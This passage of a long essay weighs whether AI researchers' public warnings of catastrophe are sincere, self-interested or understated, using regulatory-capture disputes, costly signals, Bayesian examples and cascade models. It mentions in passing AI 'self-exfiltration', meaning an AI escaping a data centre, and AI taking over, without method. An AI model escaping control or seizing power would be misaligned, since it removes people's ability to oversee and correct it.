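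The share price also rose by 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have liked the caution, but they may also have been reacting to rumours, which Nolan says had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI.

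A company can therefore warn of catastrophe and still raise $81 billion, but we can't tell whether the warnings helped, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Hubinger had kept quiet. I think the subtler charge is largely right, because Anthropic does benefit from its reputation for worrying about catastrophe. I know of no evidence for the cruder charge, that Hubinger posted his estimate to push up the share price.

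### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry shapes rules to suit itself. A company might frighten the government into passing safety rules that the company can afford to follow but its smaller competitors cannot. If complying with a new law cost every AI developer $10 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend half of it on compliance. Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, would spend less than 0.1% of its annual revenue.

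Two of the best-known researchers in the field made this accusation in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Hinton replied to Ng that his own case did not fit the theory, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

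Two years later the target was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay based on a speech in Berkeley, compares humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light goes on the creatures are real. Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid". On 14 October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, quoted Clark's post about the essay and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Lee (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic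 of "regulatory capture"*.

Clark's essay contains evidence for both sides. He mostly asks for disclosure. He wants the public to force AI companies to share data about jobs, mental health and models that misbehave, which would be an unlikely way to crush start-ups. But he also writes that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Anthropic clearly wants more regulation, so the dispute is about who would benefit from it.

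If Anthropic were after regulatory capture, it should favour rules that weigh most heavily on small companies. A week after Sacks's post, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) pointed to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The start-up in the example above would pay nothing. When Anthropic first backed the bill, Amodei told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". Even if he was protecting Anthropic's reputation, start-ups below the threshold are exempt.

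The exemption addresses Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but the law could still help Anthropic against competitors of its own size, and a future law could be worse. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. In a post defending the company, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks responded that a federal agency for AI would leave models waiting for approval, like drivers at a licensing office, while China carried on. Ng's worry about open-source AI is harder to dismiss, because Amodei wants rules that "leave room" for freely downloadable models while dealing with their risks, and how much room they leave depends on the details.

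In the same exchange, the investor Gavin Baker made nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, increasing opposition to data centres and making business harder for AI companies. Amodei denied being the main cause and said the industry had lost the public's trust by not yet delivering on its promises. If Baker is right, the warnings have hurt Anthropic's business too, because it needs data centres as much as its competitors do.

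Anthropic has little sway over the federal government. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to one of its models, and the Defense Department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's technology, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute with the Pentagon was about military use, not extinction. But Anthropic links its political troubles to its opinions in its S-1, where it wrote that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the consequences Anthropic foresees, including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Anthropic told investors that it would continue to speak out anyway.

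By September 2026 Sacks had a different argument. According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a company building advanced AI "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity", and that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or let someone else take over. This criticism applies only if Amodei believes his warnings, whereas the charge of fear-mongering suggests that he doesn't, or that he exaggerates. Sacks could reply that Amodei is unfit to lead the company either way.

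### Attention

Andreessen's 2023 essay also contains the best statement of the charge that people warn of catastrophe to seem important. He repeats the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and later agonised over it. Von Neumann said that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. A researcher who says "I may have helped to build something that will kill everyone" is also saying that the work matters enormously.

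Warnings can bring fame. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller in 2025. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast was circulating when Coxon resigned, and Coxon went from almost unknown to internationally famous overnight.

The accusation that researchers want attention is the hardest to test, because anyone who believes a catastrophe is coming also needs attention to prevent it. One clue is whether they say accurate things that make the story less exciting. Hubinger added that present models pose little risk, and Coxon, asked by WIRED whether Anthropic was cutting corners, answered, "No, not yet." Coxon also told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly". But his comments about timing grew more alarming as the interviews went on, which could be because he enjoyed the audience or because journalists kept pressing him for dates.

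### What some of them gave up

A costly signal, an act too expensive for someone who is only pretending, is better evidence of sincerity than a claim to be sincere. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, or become his outright. Axios notes that others who resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably kept their shares.

Kokotajlo risked money he had already earned. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise not to criticise it, and he understood that he would lose his vested equity if he refused. He refused, though he told the New York Times that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry, so he did not lose the money. But he couldn't have known that when he decided, so his refusal is still evidence against a financial motive.

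Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a researcher is sincere. If 20 percent of sincere researchers would walk away from valuable shares, and only 2 percent of insincere ones would, then

P(sincere | walks away) = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50) ≈ 0.91

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 2 percent of insincere researchers would leave. People also leave jobs because they are unhappy, want fame or expect a better offer. If 10 percent of insincere researchers would leave, the probability of sincerity rises only to 67 percent. These other motives matter for Coxon, who gained an enormous audience and still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He could in theory profit from damage to Anthropic, but he accused both companies in the same sentence, which makes that motive less likely. Hinton's resignation is a weaker signal than Kokotajlo's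 refusal, because Hinton was 75 and already famous when he left Google. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so he has sent no such signal, though he did risk annoying his employer.

A sincere researcher can be wrong. In 2011 some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping believed his prediction that the world would end on 21 May so firmly that they spent their savings on advertisements for it. Giving up equity shows that a researcher believes the danger is real, but listeners still have to ask whether the researcher is in a position to know.

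One employee's sincerity also doesn't rule out self-interest on the company's part. If Anthropic benefits from looking worried, it can hire people who really are worried and let them talk, and their honesty makes the advertising more effective.

### Money on the other side

Many people who dismiss the risk would lose money if governments took it seriously. Sacks is a venture capitalist. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that his financial disclosures showed at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, though his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI and in 2025 helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation. Baker is an investor who complained openly about the effect on business. Ng runs AI companies and a fund that starts new ones. When LeCun accused others of regulatory capture, his employer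 was giving its models away, and rules against doing so could have hurt it. He has since founded his own company.

Sceptics can also want attention. Gary Marcus, Cal Newport, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have written books about technology, and a reputation for seeing through hype helps sell those books. Marcus would be embarrassed to say that the AI companies had been right, as Yudkowsky would be to say that there was nothing to worry about.

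Of the people who warn about AI, the richest are those who also build it. Amodei and his six co-founders together hold about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Paypers. That stake gives them a powerful reason to believe that AI can be built safely and that they are the right people to build it. Some critics suspect Amodei of exaggerating the danger for money, but money may be more likely to lead him to underestimate it.

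People who dismiss the risk rarely make sacrifices that would show they are sincere. An investor who calls the danger negligible would keep investing whether or not they believed it, so listeners learn nothing about their sincerity from the investment. This is partly bad luck for the sceptics, since someone who thinks AI is safe has no reason to give up shares in AI companies.

### What a motive can show

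A motive affects how much weight a listener should give to someone's word. Suppose a listener sees a 5 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. An independent expert who would say "it is dangerous" 90 percent of the time if it were, and 30 percent of the time if it were not, now says so. The listener's estimate should rise to about 14 percent:

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

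Then the listener discovers that the expert has a financial interest and would have said "dangerous" 90 percent of the time whether or not it was true. The statement is therefore not evidence in either direction, and the estimate should return to 5 percent. Lowering it further would mean treating the expert's bias as evidence of safety. People make this kind of mistake when they conclude that AI must be safe because those who warn about it have something to gain, or that it must be dangerous because Sacks owns shares.

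A speaker's motives matter most when listeners have no other way to judge a claim. Listeners had only Coxon's word that colleagues are privately afraid until Hubinger and others confirmed it. A p(doom) also depends largely on the judgement of the person giving it, so it is reasonable to ask what that person stands to gain. Motives matter less for an argument, because listeners can examine its premises whoever makes it. Nor does it matter who profits from talking about the attack on Hugging Face, since the attack happened either way.

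## Do researchers say less in public than they believe?

Several people who have worked at AI companies describe colleagues who are more frightened than they sound. Critics who question a researcher's motives usually suspect exaggeration instead. If the insiders are right, listeners who discount a public warning as hype may end up further from what the researcher believes.

Researchers can hold back without lying by giving the low end of a range, choosing a milder word, leaving out the number or avoiding the subject. This is self-censorship if they do it because of the reaction they expect, but an outsider can rarely tell whether that is the reason or whether they are not very worried or have never thought hard about the question.

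### Accounts from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon made the best-known claim of this kind, that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. If Samuel Marks is also right that concern rises with seniority, the gap may be widest among the people journalists most want to quote. Axios provides some outside support. Its reporters talked with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and thought these people sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned".

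None of this evidence compares a named person's private statements with their public ones. Coxon was also describing tone. An executive who mentions "serious risks" in an interview and admits in private to being terrified may have the same estimate in mind both times. Anthropic's founders set up the company partly because they were worried about AI, so its most senior people may have been the most worried from the start. That could explain Marks's observation even if senior staff don't know anything alarming. Dario Amodei, the most senior of them, has publicly given an estimate as high as 25 percent.

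Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has explained how researchers might come to soften what they say in public. He was speaking in a 2025 online discussion about whether safety staff should publicly call for a halt to the race for superintelligence. He guessed that large companies let employees appear on podcasts or talk to journalists only if they trust them not to cause headlines by saying something shocking. An employee who causes such a headline loses the permission. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and hosts have a reason not to annoy the company because they want to keep interviewing its staff. Researchers can still discuss the danger, but they may choose jargon that is hard to turn into a headline, such as "self-exfiltration" for an AI escaping from a data centre.

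Nanda said he tells only the truth in interviews but is careful with the more provocative parts. He conceded that people who took one of his recent podcasts as his full opinion might draw the wrong conclusions. He thinks listeners should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind.

He didn't expect AI companies to fire people for their opinions, because firing them could create martyrs. He was more worried that bad publicity would lead senior managers to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them, and he was sure this had already happened to some extent. A researcher who shares this worry has an unselfish reason to keep quiet, since keeping their influence inside the company may help make its models safer.

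Nate Soares replied to Nanda that the audiences of such podcasts hear "lots of cheerful optimism and none of the horror". He said several elected officials had remarked to him that companies warn of great risk without asking anyone to stop them.

Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered "a vague miasma of fear" around talking publicly, especially at OpenAI. In hindsight there was often nothing definite to be afraid of. At one point this researcher hardly cared about staying at OpenAI but was still scared of angering people enough to be fired.

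An Anthropic employee said they regularly told colleagues that a worldwide moratorium on AI progress would be better than the present course, and that this had not hurt them socially. The employee expected other companies to be less tolerant, and thought people in the industry were generally "a bit cagier and less blunt" than they should be.

Employees who don't join a call for a ban may also be staying quiet because they disagree with it, not because they are hiding their fear. Nanda opposed campaigning for a ban because he thought it politically hopeless and likely to be badly carried out, and he asked readers to consider that explanation before concluding that the companies had corrupted him. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion called the odds of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades "tiny".

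### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio tries to explain why he said little about catastrophe for most of his career. He writes that he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI and followed the argument, but continued to feel good about his own research, "somehow looking the other way". He believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries off, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also writes that people find it painful to suspect that their life's work may be destructive, and look for reassuring arguments instead.

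Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT in late 2022 was to look for its failures, and it took him a month or two to become impressed. He then cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and began warning people publicly. Before that, he probably said roughly what he believed, though he had a motive not to believe anything worse. He does not mention fear of ridicule, but his account comes from memory, and few people would volunteer that they had been afraid of looking silly.

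A researcher who self-censors may give a higher estimate in an anonymous survey than in an interview, but one who has avoided thinking about the risk, as Bengio says he did, will give the same low estimate in both.

Others tried to quiet Bengio only after he had spoken. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, written about a year later, he reports that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject would take all the public's attention away from harms that AI already does to human rights. He refused, arguing that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child labourers. He also wrote that people were no longer "systematically" ridiculing extreme risks, which implies that they used to.

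### Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

Hinton usually puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but in a recorded question-and-answer session in June 2024 he said, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He added that he doesn't say so because other people think it is less, and that 10 to 20 percent is a plausible figure taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows. People sometimes claim that his real estimate is above 50 percent and that he lowers it in public out of respect for his colleagues, which is nearly right.

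"Respect" makes this sound like good manners, but Hinton was treating his colleagues' opinions as evidence. Forecasters distinguish between an independent impression, which is how likely something seems from one's own reasoning, and an all-things-considered estimate, which also allows for the fact that other informed people disagree. A simple way to get from one to the other is a weighted average:

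all-things-considered estimate = w × own impression + (1 − w) × others' average

Suppose Hinton's own impression is 55 percent, his colleagues' average is 5 percent, and he gives his own reasoning a weight w of one fifth. His all-things-considered estimate is 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 5, or 15 percent. (Only the range of 10 to 20 percent and the "more than 50" come from Hinton.)

Hinton's lower figure is what he believes after considering everything, and he would presumably give it in an anonymous survey too, so it isn't self-censorship. A researcher who self-censors might say 15 percent in public while believing 55. Hinton also disclosed both figures himself and explained the difference. Averaging makes particular sense for an estimate this uncertain. TechSpot reports that he called his 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over "just a wild guess".

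The public still loses information when experts report only the averaged figure. If five researchers' own impressions are 1, 5, 10, 30 and 54 percent, and each defers fully to the group, all five will say "20 percent". Listeners will hear perfect agreement and probably trust the figure far more than they should. Hinton's habit of giving 10 to 20 percent has a milder version of this effect, since most people who hear it don't know that he would put the danger much higher if he followed his own reasoning.

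### Evidence from climate science

Climate scientists have argued for years about whether their profession understates danger. In 2007 James Hansen, then head of a NASA climate institute, published a paper arguing that "scientific reticence" made experts on the polar ice sheets reluctant to say how fast the sea might rise. Scientific training rewards scepticism and caution, and he thought scientists worried more about raising a false alarm than about staying quiet during a disaster. He relied largely on his own experience, so his paper is closer to Coxon's testimony than to a measurement.

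In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues reviewed studies that compared climate projections with later observations, especially projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. If climate scientists were alarmist, as critics often claimed, the projections should have turned out too high. The group found more that were too low than too high. Sea level had been rising by a little over 3 millimetres a year, while the IPCC's central projection had been under 2, and Arctic sea ice had shrunk faster than most models projected. The group proposed that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and moderation, so an alarming result has to meet a higher standard than a reassuring one.

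A projection can be too low for reasons other than timidity. In 2007 the IPCC left a possible acceleration of ice flow out of its main range for sea-level rise because scientists could not yet model it well. This made the range too low, but a fearless scientist with the same models would have had the same difficulty. People can also underestimate change without any fear of sounding alarmist, as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did with AI progress. The evidence also covers only a few quantities, and the result depends on which ones are chosen. Global temperature, for instance, stayed within the IPCC's projected range. Finally, an IPCC report needs the agreement of many authors, which may favour cautious wording, whereas a researcher posting on X needs no one's agreement.

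Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, apply the climate research to AI. They warn that society could fail to deal with existential risk because people find it so hard to talk about, and they cite the 2013 paper as evidence that climate scientists may underreport their risk estimates "so as to avoid seeming alarmist". They also cite earlier work suggesting that reputation and politics can influence which problems scientists choose to study. In their preface, they suggest that sensational, science-fiction coverage deterred some academics from writing about existential risk from AI.

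Critch and Krueger recommend checking whether AI researchers feel able to give their honest views to each other and to the public, but they don't claim to have found underreporting. They also list alarmism as a danger, because people would stop listening after too many warnings that turn out to be unreasonable. Nobody can do an equivalent of the 2013 study for extinction, since nobody can compare the estimates with the outcome.

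Some scientists also play down a danger because they think caution requires it. Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection of arguing with Enrico Fermi in 1939 about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi gave it a 10 percent chance and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher who, like Fermi, is careful not to claim too much may mention a 10 percent risk of extinction only in passing, even if they don't fear anyone's reaction.

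### How silence holds and breaks

The former OpenAI employee who described the miasma of fear explained it by arguing that very few people act on their own beliefs about what is too risky to say, and almost everyone watches what everyone else is doing. The economist Timur Kuran had developed a similar idea into a theory of preference falsification, his term for publicly misrepresenting one's real view under social pressure. His best-known example is Eastern Europe in 1989. Many people who hated their governments had pretended not to, so each of them underestimated how many others felt the same way. Once the opposition became visible, regimes that had looked secure collapsed within months.

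A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how sudden such a change can be. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before that person will. Suppose ten researchers all privately put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone, which leads the one with threshold 1 to speak, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

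If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. One person speaks instead of ten, although all ten believe the same things as before and their average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer would probably conclude that the first group was full of worried researchers and that the second had one researcher with eccentric views.

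One well-known outsider can get the second group to speak. If the outsider gives a high estimate regardless of what the others do, there are two speakers, which is enough for both researchers with threshold 2 to join them. That makes four, and the rest soon follow.

Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 of the AI companies' thousands of employees would publicly ask for all the companies, including their own, to be shut down. Soares thought that even 12 respected people speaking out at one company would change what their colleagues felt able to say. Either could be right, depending on how many others would speak once 12 people had, and how many would wait for 50 or 500. Nobody can observe these thresholds, and people may not know their own. Researchers also care who has spoken, and a Nobel laureate may influence them more than a dozen junior colleagues would.

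### Agreement that everyone can see

A joint statement can solve the problem because nobody has to go first in public. Suppose an organiser takes a letter to the ten researchers who were stuck and promises to publish it only if all of them sign. Each signatory would then be joined by nine others, which is enough even for the researcher with a threshold of 9. All ten can sign, though only one would have spoken alone.

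A public list of names also creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher can learn from an anonymous survey that half the field puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, but not whether the colleague at the next desk does. Employees of Google and OpenAI made the same point in a letter about military uses of AI. They accused the US government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

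The Statement on AI Risk made it easier to voice concern about extinction in May 2023. An OpenAI employee who worried about a manager's reaction could now point to the chief executive's signature. The following year, Bengio said that systematic ridicule had stopped. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed many people in the same months, so the Statement was not the only cause of the change.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter on pacing AI development. It says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked for the US government's help because no company or country wants to slow down alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he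 signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the petition's signatories came from nearly a dozen firms and included Amodei. Employees had circulated the petition before publication, which gave them a chance to discuss it with colleagues before signing it publicly.

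Many of those who signed the letter risked little by doing so. Gold (2026) reports in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed that the industry might need to pace AI development and that Anthropic welcomed the letter. Sam Altman said much the same on a podcast that week. Staff at Google and Meta may have taken a greater risk, since Google gave only a general statement about safety and Meta declined to comment, though the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory also signed. A signature that carries almost no risk is poor evidence of how strongly someone feels, but low risk helps an organiser who wants as many people as possible to agree in public.

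More than 20 times as many employees signed the letter as Nanda had thought would ask for a shutdown. This doesn't prove him wrong, because the signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for anyone to stop, and the letter never mentions extinction. Neither document contains a probability. A researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent could sign both, so the signatures don't show how many people privately hold a high estimate.

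The preference cascade that Zvi Mowshowitz saw in September 2026 resembles the threshold model more closely, since Coxon's colleagues backed him as soon as he spoke. But Evan Hubinger had already given a higher figure for existential risk, so he was not revealing a hidden belief. In the 2025 discussion, Soares had mentioned him as someone who could apparently speak frankly and keep his job at Anthropic. The evidence for a preference cascade would be better if researchers who had publicly called the risk small then admitted that they had never thought so.

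### When alarm feeds on itself

Kuran also offered a much less flattering explanation of why many people start to voice the same fear. In 1999, he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, which is driven by repetition. The name comes from a finding in psychology that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases was the American panic in 1989 over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

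Kuran and Sunstein thought two processes drive such a cascade. People who know little about a subject reasonably treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and people who care about their reputations say what those around them want to hear. The second process is preference falsification again, but here the pressure is to sound more worried than one is.

Lichtenberg calls the first process an "information cascade", in which later observers may rationally ignore their own judgement and copy the group. A large consensus may then rest on little evidence. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each researcher has one private clue that is right two times out of three. They announce their conclusions in turn, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue. If the first two both say "dangerous", the third should say so too, even with a clue that points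 to "safe", because two clues outweigh one. The same reasoning applies to every researcher after the third.

A thousand researchers have now said "dangerous" on the strength of two clues. The chance that both clues were right is 4/9 and the chance that both were wrong is 1/9, so a consensus formed in this way is wrong one time in five:

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

Researchers can also call AI safe because their colleagues do. For years most of the AI researchers Bengio knew shared the same reasons for not worrying, and some may have been copying one another.

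AI researchers know more about AI than shoppers knew about Alar, so they have less reason to copy other people's opinions. But few of them have studied how AI might cause a catastrophe, and Hinton's lower figure shows that even a leading expert gives a lot of weight to what others think. If thousands of researchers adjust their estimates towards the opinions they hear, and those opinions come mostly from a few outspoken people, those few could move the whole field's estimates in either direction.

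In both kinds of cascade, a few people speak publicly and then many do, but the two differ in whether private beliefs change. In a preference cascade, researchers were already worried, so their answers to an anonymous survey should stay about the same while their public statements become more alarming. In an availability cascade, their survey answers should become more alarming too, or their public statements should go further than their answers. The most recent AI Impacts survey dates from December 2024, almost two years before Coxon resigned, so it can't show which kind happened in September.

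### Why testimony cannot measure the gap

Some researchers have reasons to give a number higher than they believe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspect that stating a high p(doom) signals commitment to AI safety. If so, someone who privately thinks 5 percent may be reluctant to say so among people who mostly say 30. Employees may also want to make their company's technology look powerful. Few people would admit to either motive, but admitting to having been too quiet about a danger sounds brave, so researchers' own accounts probably underreport exaggeration relative to understatement.

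The 2025 discussion also attracted people who already cared about AI safety and were willing to write about it, so it left out employees who found the subject dull or were too frightened to comment. The participants were talking about different kinds of restraint. Nanda described care with the press, and Soares wanted researchers to say that the world should stop. Neither compared the probabilities researchers held privately with those they stated publicly.

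Even an accurate count of who holds back would not reveal the overall effect. Suppose 100 researchers all privately believe 20 percent. Sixty say so, 30 say 10 percent to avoid ridicule, and 10 say 50 percent to impress their friends. The average public estimate is

(60 × 20 + 30 × 10 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 20 percent

which is exactly what they believe. Three times as many researchers understate the risk as overstate it, and anyone collecting testimony would hear plenty of true stories about restraint, yet the average is not too low. If the 30 cautious researchers said nothing at all instead of "10 percent", the average of the 70 who spoke would be about 24 percent, which is too high.

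An experiment could measure part of the gap between what AI researchers believe and what they say in public. Experimenters would ask a random sample of AI researchers to estimate the risk, telling half that their answers would be anonymous and half that their names would appear beside their answers. They would then compare the two groups' average estimates. They would also need to count the refusals in each group, since declining to answer is the easiest way to hold back. No one seems to have run such an experiment on AI researchers. It would not detect someone in Bengio's position before 2023, who would have given the same answer with or without his name on it.

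## What has speaking out cost particular people?

Employees of AI companies have described being afraid of angering a manager, losing influence or getting fired. Public cases give some indication of whether those fears are justified, but only if a person's high estimate caused the setback. In most of the best-known cases, the cause was, or may have been, an alleged leak, a former employer or a link with effective altruism instead.

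### Paul Christiano's appointments

Christiano had published unusually detailed estimates, including a 46 percent chance of a ruined future, before the US government considered him for a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department had recently set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In early 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign if he got the job. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that NIST had rushed his hiring process.

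The story relied on "at least two" anonymous sources. It didn't name anyone who had threatened to resign or say how many had, and it was published before Christiano, the institute's director or the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had responded. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, one reader doubted that the sources worked at NIST. Another replied that a threat to resign is a fairly concrete thing to report. Two sources make it likely that somebody objected, but they don't show that the staff revolted.

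The objection they described was to effective altruism, and the article mentions none of Christiano's figures. But critics of effective altruism dislike its focus on existential risk, and a high p(doom) is one sign of that focus. Some of the unease was also professional. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Kaushik also understood why scientists used to well-grounded measurement were apprehensive about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks".

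Raimondo still appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April 2024 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*), but his estimate shaped the coverage. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that people had called him a "former AI doomer" and quoted his podcast remark about a 50-50 chance of doom. Other outlets put "doomer" in their headlines.

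Christiano also kept a government role when the administration changed. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September 2026 he was a senior technical adviser there. That month he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that this committee has the final say over the release of new models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he also became a director of the company, but the foundation's announcement calls him a non-voting observer there. In his government role he must stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

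The foundation counted his worries in his favor, praising him for taking the possibility of catastrophe seriously and saying its governance was stronger with people prepared to "challenge prevailing assumptions". He had just said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. TechCrunch called him "a prominent AI doomer" in a headline reproduced in Chronicle's *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors*. In Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), critics accused AI companies of recruiting senior officials to influence regulation, a complaint unrelated to his views on catastrophe. He continued to speak out after joining the board, warning on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

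Few people could expect the same treatment as Christiano. He was already a leading figure in his field, and both jobs were about safety, where an employer may want someone who worries about catastrophe. A computer-vision researcher with the same p(doom) and an average publication record would have neither advantage.

### A director who had worked for Anthropic

The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he lost the position in April 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. But a Commerce Department official said that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan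 to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

Neither account mentions anything Burns had said about catastrophe. The administration's legal fight with Anthropic was reason enough for it to reject someone from the company. Christiano, who had published his estimates, remained an adviser to the same institute. The comparison is rough because an adviser attracts less attention than a director, but it suggests that in 2026 where someone had worked could hurt them more in Washington than their estimate of catastrophe.

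### Laughter at the White House

Ridicule is easier to document. On 30 March 2023 Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an open letter in which a thousand people warned of AI's "profound risks". She answered with the administration's principles for safe AI. Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

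The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter from the room and from Jean-Pierre. Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre said the administration was taking AI very seriously and had "a comprehensive process in place", then thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter, who wanted to ask about a colleague detained in Russia, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

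Some of the laughter in the briefing room was for Doocy's deadpan delivery. He never named Yudkowsky, so few people there can have thought less of Yudkowsky in particular. But the press treated the subject as comedy too. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* referred to a "looming robot apocalypse", and the headline of Asher (2023), *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, described the press secretary laughing at a question about the end of the world. The letter, which had many signatories and milder wording, had received a serious reply a minute earlier. Yudkowsky had no government or university post that the laughter could put at risk, and in 2025 he had a bestseller on the same theme.

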